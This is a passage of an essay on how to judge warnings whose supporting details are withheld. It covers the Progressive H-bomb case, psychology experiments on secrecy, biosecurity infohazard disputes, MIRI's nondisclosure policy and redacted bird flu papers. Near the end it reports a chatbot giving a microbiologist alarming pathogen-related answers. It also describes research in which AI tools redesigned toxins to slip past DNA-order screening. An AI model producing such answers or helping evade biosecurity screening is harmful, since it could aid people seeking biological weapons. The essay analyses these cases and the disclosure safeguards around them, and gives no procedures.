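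In 1979 the freelance journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining the principle of the hydrogen bomb. He had no security clearance and little scientific training. He had worked it out from public documents, visits to weapons plants and conversations with people in the industry. He wanted to show that secrecy mainly prevented public debate.

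The government asked a federal court to stop publication, and several cabinet members and the physicist Hans Bethe supported it with sworn statements. Judge Robert Warren read the article and granted a preliminary injunction in March. He thought the magazine should wait because wrongly restricting its freedom of speech would be a much less serious mistake than wrongly allowing publication, which might contribute to a nuclear war.

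While the magazine appealed, the secret came out in other ways. A researcher found declassified reports with sensitive details on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, described the principle in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Wisconsin printed the letter in September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

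The case undermines the second premise in the argument for withholding, that people who would misuse the mechanism don't already have it and wouldn't soon find it. If two amateurs could work out the principle, a government weapons laboratory could too, and five countries already had hydrogen bombs. Anyone else would still have needed a working atomic bomb, rare materials and a great deal of engineering. The lawsuit also made the article more useful to foreign readers, because Morland's version contained errors and no outsider could have been confident it was roughly right without the government's reaction.

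No one is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. This is evidence against a large danger, but much weaker evidence against a small one. If publication had added a 10% chance per year that somebody would do so, the chance of nobody doing so in 47 years would be 0.9⁴⁷, or about 0.7%. At 1% per year, it would be 0.99⁴⁷, or about 62%. Warren was worried about a catastrophe that could kill millions, so even a 1% chance per year might have justified his decision if the injunction could have kept the secret, but the injunction protected it for six months.

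Warren's ruling also complicates the lesson of *Reynolds*. This time the judge saw the disputed material, together with secret evidence from people who understood it, but many observers, including some nuclear scientists, still thought his decision was wrong. They mostly accepted that the article resembled the classified idea, but disagreed with him about how hard the idea was to find and how much it would help. He could not settle either question by reading the article.

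### Experiments on how listeners react

In these cases, institutions and experts had years to argue. Psychologists and economists have tested how ordinary listeners react more immediately, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, secrecy made information look better. In another, people were too lenient about missing information, and in a third, they harshly judged those who withheld it.

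*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on secrecy in American foreign policy. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online evaluated four foreign politicians who were running for office, and gave more weight to information about them if it was labelled secret. The second used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. According to the Lowy Institute, some participants read that the State Department's paper had been classified at the time, and others read this about the National Security Council's. On average, participants rated a paper's quality higher when it was the one described as classified.

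In the third experiment, people saw a National Security Council document and again rated its quality higher when it was presented as secret. The effect was small. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11, a difference of 0.53, or about 5% of the scale's length. Despite Richey's title, the 97 people in the first experiment were not intelligence analysts. Analysts see secret documents every day and may be more or less impressed by them.

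Rating secret information more highly may be reasonable. Travers and colleagues suggest that people have learned the habit partly because secret information sometimes is better, especially when rivals compete. A government that spends heavily to protect a document presumably values it. But the participants could read the text themselves, and it was the same whichever label it carried.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument that a buyer should assume the worst about an unlabelled box. In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guess was closer to the number, while senders earned more when the guess was higher. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom described, receivers would treat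 silence as a 1 and senders would reveal every higher number.

Senders in the experiment revealed their high numbers and hid many of the low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high when the sender said nothing. If senders hide only 1 and 2, for example, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 is a point too high on average, and a sender with a 2 has gained by hiding it. Senders hid low numbers because they expected receivers to guess too high. Their predictions of the receivers' behaviour were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses hid more.

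*Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports the third set of experiments, seven studies of how people judge those who decline to answer questions about themselves. In the first, participants chose between two possible dates who had filled in a questionnaire about bad behaviour, such as stealing or hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. One had answered all five questions. The other had given the same answer to three of them and ticked "Choose not to answer" for the other two. Almost 80% preferred the person who had answered everything, according to Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information*.

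Some of that preference is reasonable. If the first person answered "never" to every question, the second could only be as good or worse. But of the participants who saw a first person answer "frequently", the worst answer available, to every question, 64% still chose that person, even though the second could not have behaved worse and might have behaved better. Similarly, 89% of participants would rather hire an applicant who admitted to getting an F, the lowest grade, than one who refused to state their lowest grade.

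The researchers also tested whether people would act on this judgement when money was at stake. In one experiment, each participant received $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner could then choose how much to return. Participants sent less to partners who had declined to answer personal questions.

### Why the results differ

Participants in these experiments judged different things. Travers and colleagues asked them how good a document was, Jin and colleagues asked them to guess a hidden number, and John and colleagues mostly asked them which person they would choose or trust. A listener could easily respond to a single warning by being slightly more impressed by the missing evidence because it is secret, assuming that it is fairly good, and thinking the speaker evasive.

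There is a hint of this in the experiment on exam grades. Leslie John told the Harvard Gazette in *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016) that she had expected participants to assume the worst about the missing answer. Instead, they guessed that the applicant who refused to answer had a significantly better lowest grade than the one with the F, but they still trusted the one with the F more. The harsh judgement in John's experiments was about character. Participants' guesses about the grades fit quite well with the number game, where receivers also failed to treat silence as the worst possible news.

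None of the three experiments closely resembles a warning of catastrophe. People who read a secret government paper can see its argument, but those who hear of a withheld risk argument are told only that it is secret. The result suggests that secrecy might make a warning sound more authoritative, but the effect could be larger or smaller when there is nothing to read. It might also depend on who is speaking. Participants were responding to the State Department and the National Security Council, and a stranger on the internet who mentions a secret document may get the opposite reaction.

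In the number game the content is missing, as in a withheld argument, but the only reason to hide a number is that it is low. Someone with a dangerous argument may withhold it to prevent harm, which is why a withheld argument kept a credibility of 0.43 in the earlier model. A receiver who was far too lenient about hidden numbers in the laboratory might be about right about withheld arguments. The experiment shows that people tend not to work out who benefits from silence, but it can't show whether they believe withheld warnings too much.

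Declining to answer the personal questions in the experiments resembles declining to tell a journalist how a catastrophe would happen. John said that the effect appears where people expect an answer, such as after a direct question, and that an interviewer who never asked about drugs would not notice the omission. A claimant who warns the public will almost always face the direct question. However, most people in the experiments just declined to answer and did not say that the answer could hurt somebody else.

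In one variation, some participants learned that a computer fault had removed the missing answers. They felt somewhat warmer towards people whose answers had been lost this way than towards those who had refused to answer, but they still preferred someone whose answers were complete. A good excuse may therefore reduce the penalty for withholding without removing it. "This would help a terrorist" is a more serious excuse than a computer fault, but the claimant chose it, and listeners can't easily check it.

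People who withhold information also seem to misjudge how others will react. When participants imagined applying for a job and being asked whether they had used drugs, 70% thought it better not to answer than to admit drug use. Participants playing the employer preferred the applicant who admitted it. John tentatively suggests that people learn from the feedback they can see. They see the listener's face when they confess something shocking, but rarely find out how much trust they lose by saying nothing. Someone who withholds a dangerous mechanism could make the same mistake, because they can vividly imagine a terrorist reading the explanation but may never hear from the listeners who stopped believing them.

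Feedback matters for listeners too. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not suspicious enough of silence when they did not get repeated feedback about the withheld numbers. A buyer who opens a hundred unlabelled boxes will soon learn what they tend to contain, but someone who hears warnings of catastrophe rarely finds out what was withheld. When the information does come out, it may take half a century, as in *Reynolds*.

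## The dispute over secrecy in biosecurity and AI risk research

The Air Force's accident report was eventually released, so people could compare it with what the Air Force had claimed. In current disputes about biology and AI, outsiders have to decide what to believe while the details are still secret. Much of the argument has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many of them worry that an engineered pandemic could end civilisation, but some who work on the problem will not explain how that could happen.

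### A philosopher asks for the details

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that people overestimate existential risks, threats that could permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future. He discusses this view in *David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical. In July 2023 he began a series about biological risk on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He wrote that the series had been hard to write because he could not get anyone to tell him exactly what the risk was supposed to be.

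He had asked high-ranking effective altruists, including some who worked on biosecurity, and they told him the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for independent evaluation, and they refused. One said they understood why he couldn't believe them if they would not argue in detail, and that they could live with that.

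Thorstad's series argues that the existential risk from biology may be lower than many effective altruists suppose. He can reasonably give little weight to an argument he has never heard, and even one of the people who refused to share it with him agreed. Treating the refusals as a sign that the secret argument is bad would be a further inference.

The refusal to tell Thorstad is very weak evidence that the argument is unsound, because almost anyone with a dangerous secret would keep it from a blogger who was about to write on the subject. The refusal to approach a government agency is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that people with a sound secret argument would turn down such a review 30% of the time, and people with an unsound one 60% of the time. Someone who had thought the argument 50% likely to be sound should then lower that estimate to about 33%.

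Someone with a sound argument might still turn down the review because they had already briefed officials and did not want to say so, or because they thought convincing one philosopher was not worth the trouble. They might also distrust the agency, since people with official clearance sometimes turn out to be dangerous. Bakerlee and Alexanian mention Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. Thorstad did not report which reasons he heard, whom he asked or how many of them refused. Readers therefore cannot check his account much better than he could check the secret argument, although other people in the field describe similar experiences.

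### When the reasons are secret too

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish had described the same problem from inside the movement in *Bioinfohazards* (2019). They wrote that newcomers are told to stay away from the subject, that a cry of "Info hazard!" ends discussions by fiat, and that nobody can explain why, because the explanation might also be hazardous.

This goes further than withholding a mechanism. A locksmith who says "I won't tell you how this lock fails, because burglars could use it" has given a reason the customer can examine. The customer might reply that burglars already know, or that every shop in the street has replaced the lock. If the locksmith won't say whether the problem concerns burglars at all, the customer has no stated reason to dispute.

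Crawford and colleagues' main worry was practical: people who can't learn the reasons for a rule can't apply it to new cases, so they may spread a dangerous idea with good intentions, not knowing it is dangerous. They may also move to a forum that has no rules. The post tries to solve this by setting out general principles that newcomers can learn without hearing dangerous details.

The authors take the danger of sharing seriously. In one of their examples, the New Zealand authorities believe that farmers smuggled in a rabbit disease in 1997 and released it as pest control after the government had refused permission to use it. But they also describe a conversation that may have prevented harm. In the early 1970s the graduate student Janet Mertz mentioned that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, pointed out to her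 supervisor that the virus caused tumours in small animals and that the bacteria the laboratory worked with grow in the human gut. The laboratory had not fully thought this through, and Pollack could raise the problem only because Mertz had talked about the plan.

Gregory Lewis, the lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, replied that the post's diagnosis was partly wrong. In his experience, information hazards are often not the main reason people in biosecurity are discreet. He described a mature field with powerful interest groups, where even a safe topic such as better oversight of risky research can be politically delicate. A clumsy newcomer could discredit a good idea or alienate the officials whose support it needs. One of the post's authors answered that people had still cut short several of her discussions about disease by raising infohazards, and that some of them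 seemed to understand the term better than the biology.

Both accounts can be true, and together they are worse for the listener than either alone. If people use "infohazard" for both dangerous recipes and diplomatic embarrassment, a listener learns little from the word about how dangerous the missing information is. This is easy to fix, since someone who stays silent to avoid annoying a ministry can usually say that the matter is politically sensitive.

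### Choosing between causes and advising governments

*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023) argues that secrecy makes it harder for effective altruists to compare very different problems and put money where it does the most good. The choice between working on biology and working on AI depends partly on whether humanity would be more likely to recover from a terrible pandemic or die out. But people treat even thinking about this likelihood as hazardous, whereas researchers who worry about AI argue about their scenarios in public. The post also criticises Open Philanthropy, a large donor in the field that funded its author's research, for controlling who enters the field while having too little staff time to explain its thinking.

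Published forecasts do not solve the problem. A commenter on the post cites a tournament that asked two groups about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, put the risk from engineered pathogens at 13.5% of the risk from nuclear war, while subject experts put it at 182%. The experts may know about dangers that the forecasters have not heard of, or people who already feared pathogens may be more likely to become experts on them. An outsider who can't see the experts' reasons has no good way to decide between these explanations.

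Bakerlee and Alexanian think comparing risks rarely requires secret details. They say they worked out their own priorities mostly from past weapons programmes and from experiments that made pathogens more dangerous. If they are right, the public evidence should be enough to make the case to someone like Thorstad. That evidence supports the claim that a pandemic could kill many millions of people, because such pandemics have happened. It is weaker evidence for extinction, which has no precedent and is the outcome Thorstad doubts. One commenter on the governance post thought that any scenario detailed enough to convince people who compare existential risks would probably be too hazardous to be worth sharing. An outsider can therefore accept the public case for preparing for pandemics and remain unconvinced that one is likely to kill everybody.

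Some writers publish their conclusions without claiming to prove them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* sets out its author's view of how much risk comes from each source, because that affects whether to prioritise, for example, safer laboratories or a stronger weapons treaty. The author aims to share a worldview rather than to persuade sceptics. Readers can at least see where they disagree, even if they can't settle who is right.

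Policy advice is harder, because somebody has to pay to carry it out. The governance post gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population (80 million people) would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year before storage. A government will want to know why cheaper masks wouldn't do, and an adviser who won't describe the feared pathogen can't fully explain, because the answer depends on what the pathogen would be like.

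A commenter with an interest in policy suggested using the least hazardous justification available. Natural pandemics are enough to justify a stockpile of basic masks, and laboratory accidents are probably enough to justify better respirators. Only a few policies need an argument about terrorists. This is good advice when the public argument supports the policy, because officials can check it. But suppose that natural pandemics and accidents justify five million respirators, and an adviser wants 80 million because of a secret threat. An adviser who offers only the public argument is then withholding the argument for most of the request without saying so. It would be more honest to tell officials that the case for the other 75 million rests on something they haven't seen.

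The governance post also quotes an anonymous mentor of its author, who thought that unexplained advice made outsiders suspicious and was already causing a backlash against effective altruism in biosecurity. A reader who later saw this claim in Thorstad's series traced it to the post and found no examples there. Tessa Alexanian offered some, but she would have called them suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash. The reader looked at one and doubted that it had much to do with secrecy, since its author mainly thought that the feared events were very unlikely. The claim may still be true, but people who criticized others for unsupported claims had repeated it without evidence, and each repetition made it seem better established.

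### Eleven experts disagree

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* gives a better idea of the range of opinion among people who have heard more of the details. The careers organisation, which has roots in effective altruism, asked biosecurity experts how to manage information hazards and published eleven replies. The experts came from government, foundations, universities and companies, and only some considered themselves effective altruists. The organisation chose people it thought trustworthy, so the replies are not a representative sample of the field.

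The most cautious expert would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the intended audience. This expert is most afraid of attracting attention, and points out that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was one of the most closely guarded secrets. The expert thinks biosecurity needs more specialists but should never become a mass movement.

Another expert favours publicising vulnerabilities because fixing them takes political will and money, which governments won't supply for a problem they have never heard of. After researchers synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, this expert drew attention to the danger because too few people were worried that somebody could make smallpox in a similar way. Adversaries able to exploit such an advance can presumably read the scientific literature, and people without the skills could do very little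 with the idea.

The two disagree mostly about the people in between, who have the skills but haven't had the idea. If there are many of them, a public warning could prompt one of them to act. The al-Qaeda email described earlier shows that warnings can create interest, but al-Qaeda never produced a working biological weapon, so it is a poor example of a group that lacked only the idea.

One expert takes a third view, that talking about biological weapons more realistically would make them less attractive. The expert complains about exciting stories in which somebody builds a weapon in a garage in two months and kills a billion people, when in reality it would take years and a great deal of money, and the person would probably get caught. Describing those obstacles in general terms may well put people off, but a precise list would be riskier because it could show a determined attacker which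 problems to work on.

The same expert gives what may be the collection's best practical argument against secrecy. Companies that make DNA to order have to decide whether a customer's sequence is dangerous, and they can ask the government for help. But the government tells them about only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, because it regards the rest as an information hazard. The companies may therefore fail to recognise an order they are supposed to stop. This shows that secrecy can weaken a defence that depends on the secret information, though not that the sequences should be made public.

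Some of the other answers depend on who can reach the right audience. An expert in government can pass a discovery directly to officials who can act on it, and wants safe channels for academics, who usually can't. Another would never give away recipes. In 2004, American advisers accepted the case for publishing the genetic sequences of all pathogens, but this expert thinks cheaper DNA synthesis has overturned it. An expert who thinks hard about the purpose of sharing warns that anyone who describes outlandish scenarios clumsily can lose credibility and struggle to regain it.

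Several experts also objected that secrecy harms the field itself. When one of them started working in biosecurity, they found it surprisingly hard to get anybody to define the problem. This expert thinks secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and causes resentment and ridicule among people who might have helped.

The most serious accusation comes from an expert who keeps other people's secrets to be cooperative but thinks excessive caution does more damage than carelessness. This expert says a few people have used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of power and influence. The expert likes most of them, but says that on subjects the expert knows well enough to judge, they make too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. The expert also thinks their secret scenarios probably contain severe mistakes that nobody else can find.

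Here an insider is applying Goldman's track-record test, described earlier. The test is a sensible way to judge a secret argument, because people who are careless in public are unlikely to be careful in private. But the expert gives no names or examples, so readers can't apply the test themselves. One anonymous professional's claim that the error rate is too high is some evidence, but one of the people accused might have claimed the opposite.

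### MIRI keeps its research private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest case in AI of a declared policy of secrecy. On 22 November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the normal practice among researchers of publishing a result unless there is a reason not to.

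MIRI was looking for the right concepts for making advanced AI safe, and Soares thought it hard to predict whether those concepts would also help people build more powerful AI. He illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds to keep rounding errors within known limits. It doesn't make computers faster, so he thought a safety idea of this kind would be harmless and MIRI should spread it widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can. A safety idea of that kind might speed up AI in ways nobody could foresee for years. Since MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would find, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

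Soares also gave reasons that had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders would get much from half-finished ideas. Researchers had reported that they thought more freely in private, because they no longer had to consider where an idea might lead before mentioning it to a colleague. *On MIRI's new research directions*, a discussion of the announcement, includes a response that favours the policy on these grounds and compares it with advice to company founders to focus on very few things. Soares accepted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers, and called this a real drawback.

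Soares wrote with unusual openness that he was trying to convey what he believed but not necessarily why, and that he was not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person. Readers therefore knew what MIRI was withholding and roughly why, but had little evidence about whether the research was any good.

Larks, the pseudonym of a reviewer who compared AI safety organisations' output with their budgets each year, found it hard to donate to MIRI in good faith given its lack of disclosure. Larks argued that donors can't give people money just because they say they are doing good things, since anyone could abuse such a rule. MIRI might also have been silent because it had failed to produce anything publishable, because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because they were hiding something bad. The staff seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at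 least believed in the work, but talented people have often spent years in isolation on something pointless.

Larks's argument does not depend on any of the unflattering explanations being likely. Donors can choose between organisations, and money given to one that publishes buys research that other people can check and use. MIRI would have needed to be considerably better than the alternatives to make up for that advantage. Donors could judge its quality only from its past work and the new work it still published.

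Other donors were more willing. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the start of a fundraiser four days after the new policy. According to MIRI (2018), 345 people gave $946,981, which passed the first target of $500,000 but not the second of $1.2 million. Nobody knows what MIRI would have raised without the policy, so the total doesn't show whether the policy helped or hurt. The average gift, about $2,700, does show why small donors seldom check. A confidential review of the research costing, say, $20,000 would have been only 2% of the total but more than seven times the average gift, so almost no individual donor would have had a reason to pay for it.

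Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, who thought the group's move to secrecy was useful if only because it would produce data on its consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and within three months of the article it was withholding GPT-2.

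The data were hard to interpret. Soares and Yudkowsky came to feel that their past AI safety research had failed, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes a turn towards policy and public outreach. It is unclear whether MIRI ever formally ended its nondisclosure policy, but the policy became less important once MIRI's main work was to persuade people, which requires public arguments.

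The most accurate of Larks's explanations now seems to be that MIRI failed to produce much. This doesn't make the secrecy dishonest, since MIRI had warned that its ideas were unfinished, and most ambitious research fails, published or not. But the judgment that the research had failed also came from MIRI. Outsiders who had read the notes might have agreed, found the mistake sooner, or noticed something valuable that MIRI had overlooked.

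### David Relman and the unnamed chatbot

In April 2026 David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has long worked on biosecurity, described an alarming exchange with an AI chatbot. He did not name the pathogen discussed or the company that made the chatbot. AI companies responded to the story.

He omitted the names of the pathogen and the company. The pathogen's name could help an attacker choose a promising weapon. The company's name could help the attacker choose which chatbot to ask, but it would also help customers, regulators and independent researchers know which one to examine. People sometimes withhold a company's name because of a contract or out of courtesy, reasons unrelated to information hazards.

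A reader could reasonably conclude that a chatbot had produced something that worried someone well qualified to judge it. A microbiologist can recognise a dangerous answer that most people would take for harmless jargon, and would also notice many kinds of nonsense. Relman's standing in the field would suffer if he had invented or badly exaggerated the exchange.

The reader could not conclude that the chatbot would enable a beginner to cause a catastrophe. A beginner, unlike an expert, may not know what to ask or which parts of an answer matter. The answer could also have been correct but already available in a library, or have seemed impressive but been useless in a laboratory. One exchange doesn't show how often the chatbot gives such answers, or whether it still does.

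The companies' replies could not settle these questions either while the chatbot remained unnamed. If readers thought it equally likely to belong to any of five companies, for example, a reassuring statement from one of them would have only a one in five chance of being about the right product. Even the chatbot's maker might have trouble defending itself in public, because the best evidence that the answer was less dangerous than Relman thought would be the answer itself, which the company would have good reason not to publish. Both Relman's argument and the company's could then be withheld from the public.

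Published research gave readers only limited help. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of the subject were at an early stage and often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. It concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk, but models have improved greatly since then, so this is weak evidence about a chatbot in 2026. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also notes that warnings of AI-enabled catastrophe rest on limited evidence, partly because no such attack has happened, and that intelligent people still disagree about how worried to be.

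Most warnings about future catastrophes don't come with a transcript, but this exchange was text, so it would be fairly easy to check. Anyone with a copy could read it, and the company could try the same questions again. A few independent microbiologists could have said whether they shared Relman's alarm without publishing any of the conversation.

### Who gains from secrecy

Secrecy can bring both money and status, and people sometimes cite these as reasons to distrust a withheld claim. The expert who complained about power in biosecurity described people whose influence depended partly on knowing things that others did not. MIRI raised nearly a million dollars just after announcing that it would keep most of its results private.

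But public claims bring rewards too, since a frightening paper can win its author citations, interviews and grants. One expert who answered 80,000 Hours was irritated by colleagues who find a scary paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse the results. Another warned against sharing information to look smarter, more important or provocative. Secrecy can also harm a career. A commenter on the governance post observed that junior researchers who work on hazardous subjects may have nothing to show an employer, and so appear to have achieved less than they have. Secrecy is easier for senior people, who already have reputations.

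It is more useful to ask whether a claimant's benefit would survive if someone competent examined the argument and found it weak than to ask only whether the claimant benefits. A researcher whose funding depends on such an examination has a reason to be careful, which is missing if the funding continues as long as nobody examines the argument. How people behave when they refuse to disclose an argument gives some evidence of these incentives.

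A justified refusal to share information is usually narrow. Bakerlee and Alexanian are happy for people to discuss the fact that some companies don't screen DNA orders properly, but would not publish a list of those companies. Readers can see where they draw the line and argue for moving it. It is a bad sign if the withheld information grows whenever somebody asks a difficult question, or comes to include things that could not help an attacker, such as how many people have read the argument and how many rejected it.

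A careful claimant will also let somebody check the claim, even if not the person who asked. The people who turned Thorstad away could have said that the CIA was unsuitable and suggested a retired virologist instead. If no reviewer is acceptable, or only those who already agree, the claim is immune to criticism, whatever the motive. Some refusals are also temporary. A claimant can promise to publish when a vaccine exists, or to reconsider in two years, and outsiders can see whether they keep the promise. MIRI set no date or general condition for releasing its results, although it said that it would eventually have to release useful findings.

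The size of the claimant's request matters at least as much. The person who told Thorstad that they could live with his disbelief was being reasonable, provided they wanted nothing from him. The same answer would be unacceptable from someone asking a government for $40 billion.

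## Publishing part of the argument: redaction and tiered access

A claimant who can't publish the mechanism can usually publish most of the rest of the argument. A government asked for $40 billion can then at least check part of the case.

### What readers can test without the mechanism

A conclusion on its own gives readers little to test, but it should be specific enough that events could contradict it, unlike "something terrible might happen". "A small team with a university laboratory could do this within five years" specifies who is supposedly dangerous and when, so readers can compare it with what such teams have managed so far.

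The structure of the argument is much more useful. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a catastrophe requires somebody to try (50%), to get the equipment (20%), to use a secret method that works (40%) and to get past the defences (50%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The risk is then

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02,

or 2%. Readers can't check the 40%, but they can argue about the other three figures. If an expert on the defences shows that the last one should be 10%, the risk falls to 0.4%. Readers can also see how much depends on the secret. Even if the method were certain to work, the risk would be only 5%, so anyone who accepts the other figures has a ceiling without knowing anything about the method. The ceiling holds only if there is no second route to the catastrophe that the claimant has left out.

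A claimant can also report how much the answer depends on the hidden figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for checking risk models that nobody can compare with real catastrophes. If a model's output barely changes when one input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. In the example, the claimant could say that the hidden figure is between 20% and 60%, which puts the total between 1% and 3%. A government that would act at 1% would not need a more precise figure.

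The probability estimate lets readers compare risks, and it commits the claimant to a number that readers can check against later statements. The kind of evidence matters because "we tested it in animals", "a computer simulation suggests it" and "three chemists thought it would work" deserve very different amounts of trust. An attacker could not learn what to do from any of these descriptions.

Readers can also test the reason for each omission if it is specific. They learn almost nothing when a claimant removes two whole chapters for "security". If the claimant removed a paragraph because it names a supplier, and says so, readers can judge whether that justifies the omission and ask for the paragraph to be restored if the supplier closes.

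### The bird flu papers

The most thorough attempt to publish only part of a dangerous result failed. In 2011 two laboratories made H5N1-based bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu experiments. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent one to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both teams, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the manuscripts.

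On 20 December 2011, officials announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the work. The advice was not binding, and Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his decision would depend heavily on whether the government had a clear plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

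Many scientists had good reason to ask for the full papers. Laboratories that tested wild and farmed birds wanted to know which mutations to look for, and other scientists wanted to find out whether existing vaccines and drugs would work. Officials therefore began to plan a system to vet these people and send them the papers.

They never set up a system for sharing the details with selected readers. Someone would have had to hold the details and decide who could see them, in countries with different laws and different ideas about who was trustworthy. The flu strain that Fouchier used came from Indonesia, and countries that supply samples expect to share in the results. American policy and law were also obstacles. Since 1985 the government's policy had been either to classify federally funded basic research or to leave it unrestricted. Export rules exempt openly published research, but they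 might have applied to a paper sent only to selected readers, and a freedom of information request might have forced an agency to release its copy.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought a small group, mostly flu experts, to Geneva. They preferred that both papers be published in full after a delay rather than quickly in redacted form, partly because they doubted anyone could soon build a working access system.

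The advisory board met again at the end of March, after Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers. Many people had imagined an airborne virus that killed most of its victims, but Fouchier made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help scientists monitor the virus in the wild. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him apply for an export licence to submit the final version.

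Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to the National Institutes of Health that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. The agency denied it.

The board's vote in March doesn't show that the details were harmless, because the choice had changed since December. The board had then recommended redaction on the understanding that the laboratories that needed the details would get them. By March there was still no way to deliver them, so redaction would have kept the details from nearly everybody, including the people watching for a pandemic. A member who still thought the details were dangerous could reasonably have voted to publish them. Redaction would also have kept only the recipe secret, because Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and the dispute had since made it famous.

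### A third party holds the data

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper using the kind of access system that officials had failed to set up in 2012. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software DNA companies use to screen orders often failed to recognise them. They worked only on computers, so they did not show how many of the redesigned toxins would be poisonous.

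Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), by Eric Horvitz, one of the paper's authors, describes how the team handled the discovery. The team adapted coordinated disclosure, the computer security practice of fixing a flaw before publishing it. For ten months it worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on better software, and published only after companies had widely adopted the fix. According to the paper, the improved software still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

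Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations. Some wanted full publication so that other researchers could repeat and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. The team then gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which sorted it into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software that generates the redesigned proteins. Anyone who wants more than the published paper has to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

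Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. The team provided an endowment to fund it permanently. Microsoft Research believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

The team had three advantages over the officials of 2012. It had about two years instead of three months, it had a fix, and it could give the data to a private organisation, which does not have to answer freedom of information requests. The third advantage is the easiest to copy. The editors who left out the genetic sequence of botulinum toxin H in 2013 could have asked a body like IBBIS to share it with vetted laboratories, and Andreas Rummel could have applied there instead of turning to Google.

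But the system works better for people who want to build on the paper than for people who think it is wrong. A critic has to convince a committee that the request is legitimate, and may then find an error that the non-disclosure terms make hard to explain in public. IBBIS, which controls access, also received its endowment from the researchers, so helping their critics could be slightly awkward. IBBIS could ease both worries by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses, and whether anyone with access has failed to reproduce the results.

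### Restricting a narrow band of data

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose tiered access to data that do not exist yet. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February, they call on governments to restrict access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" (quoted in Newsmax). They compare this with the rules that already protect medical records, which researchers can study under supervision. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, explained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the worry is less about ordinary chatbots than about specialised models that learn from genetic sequences the way chatbots learn from text.

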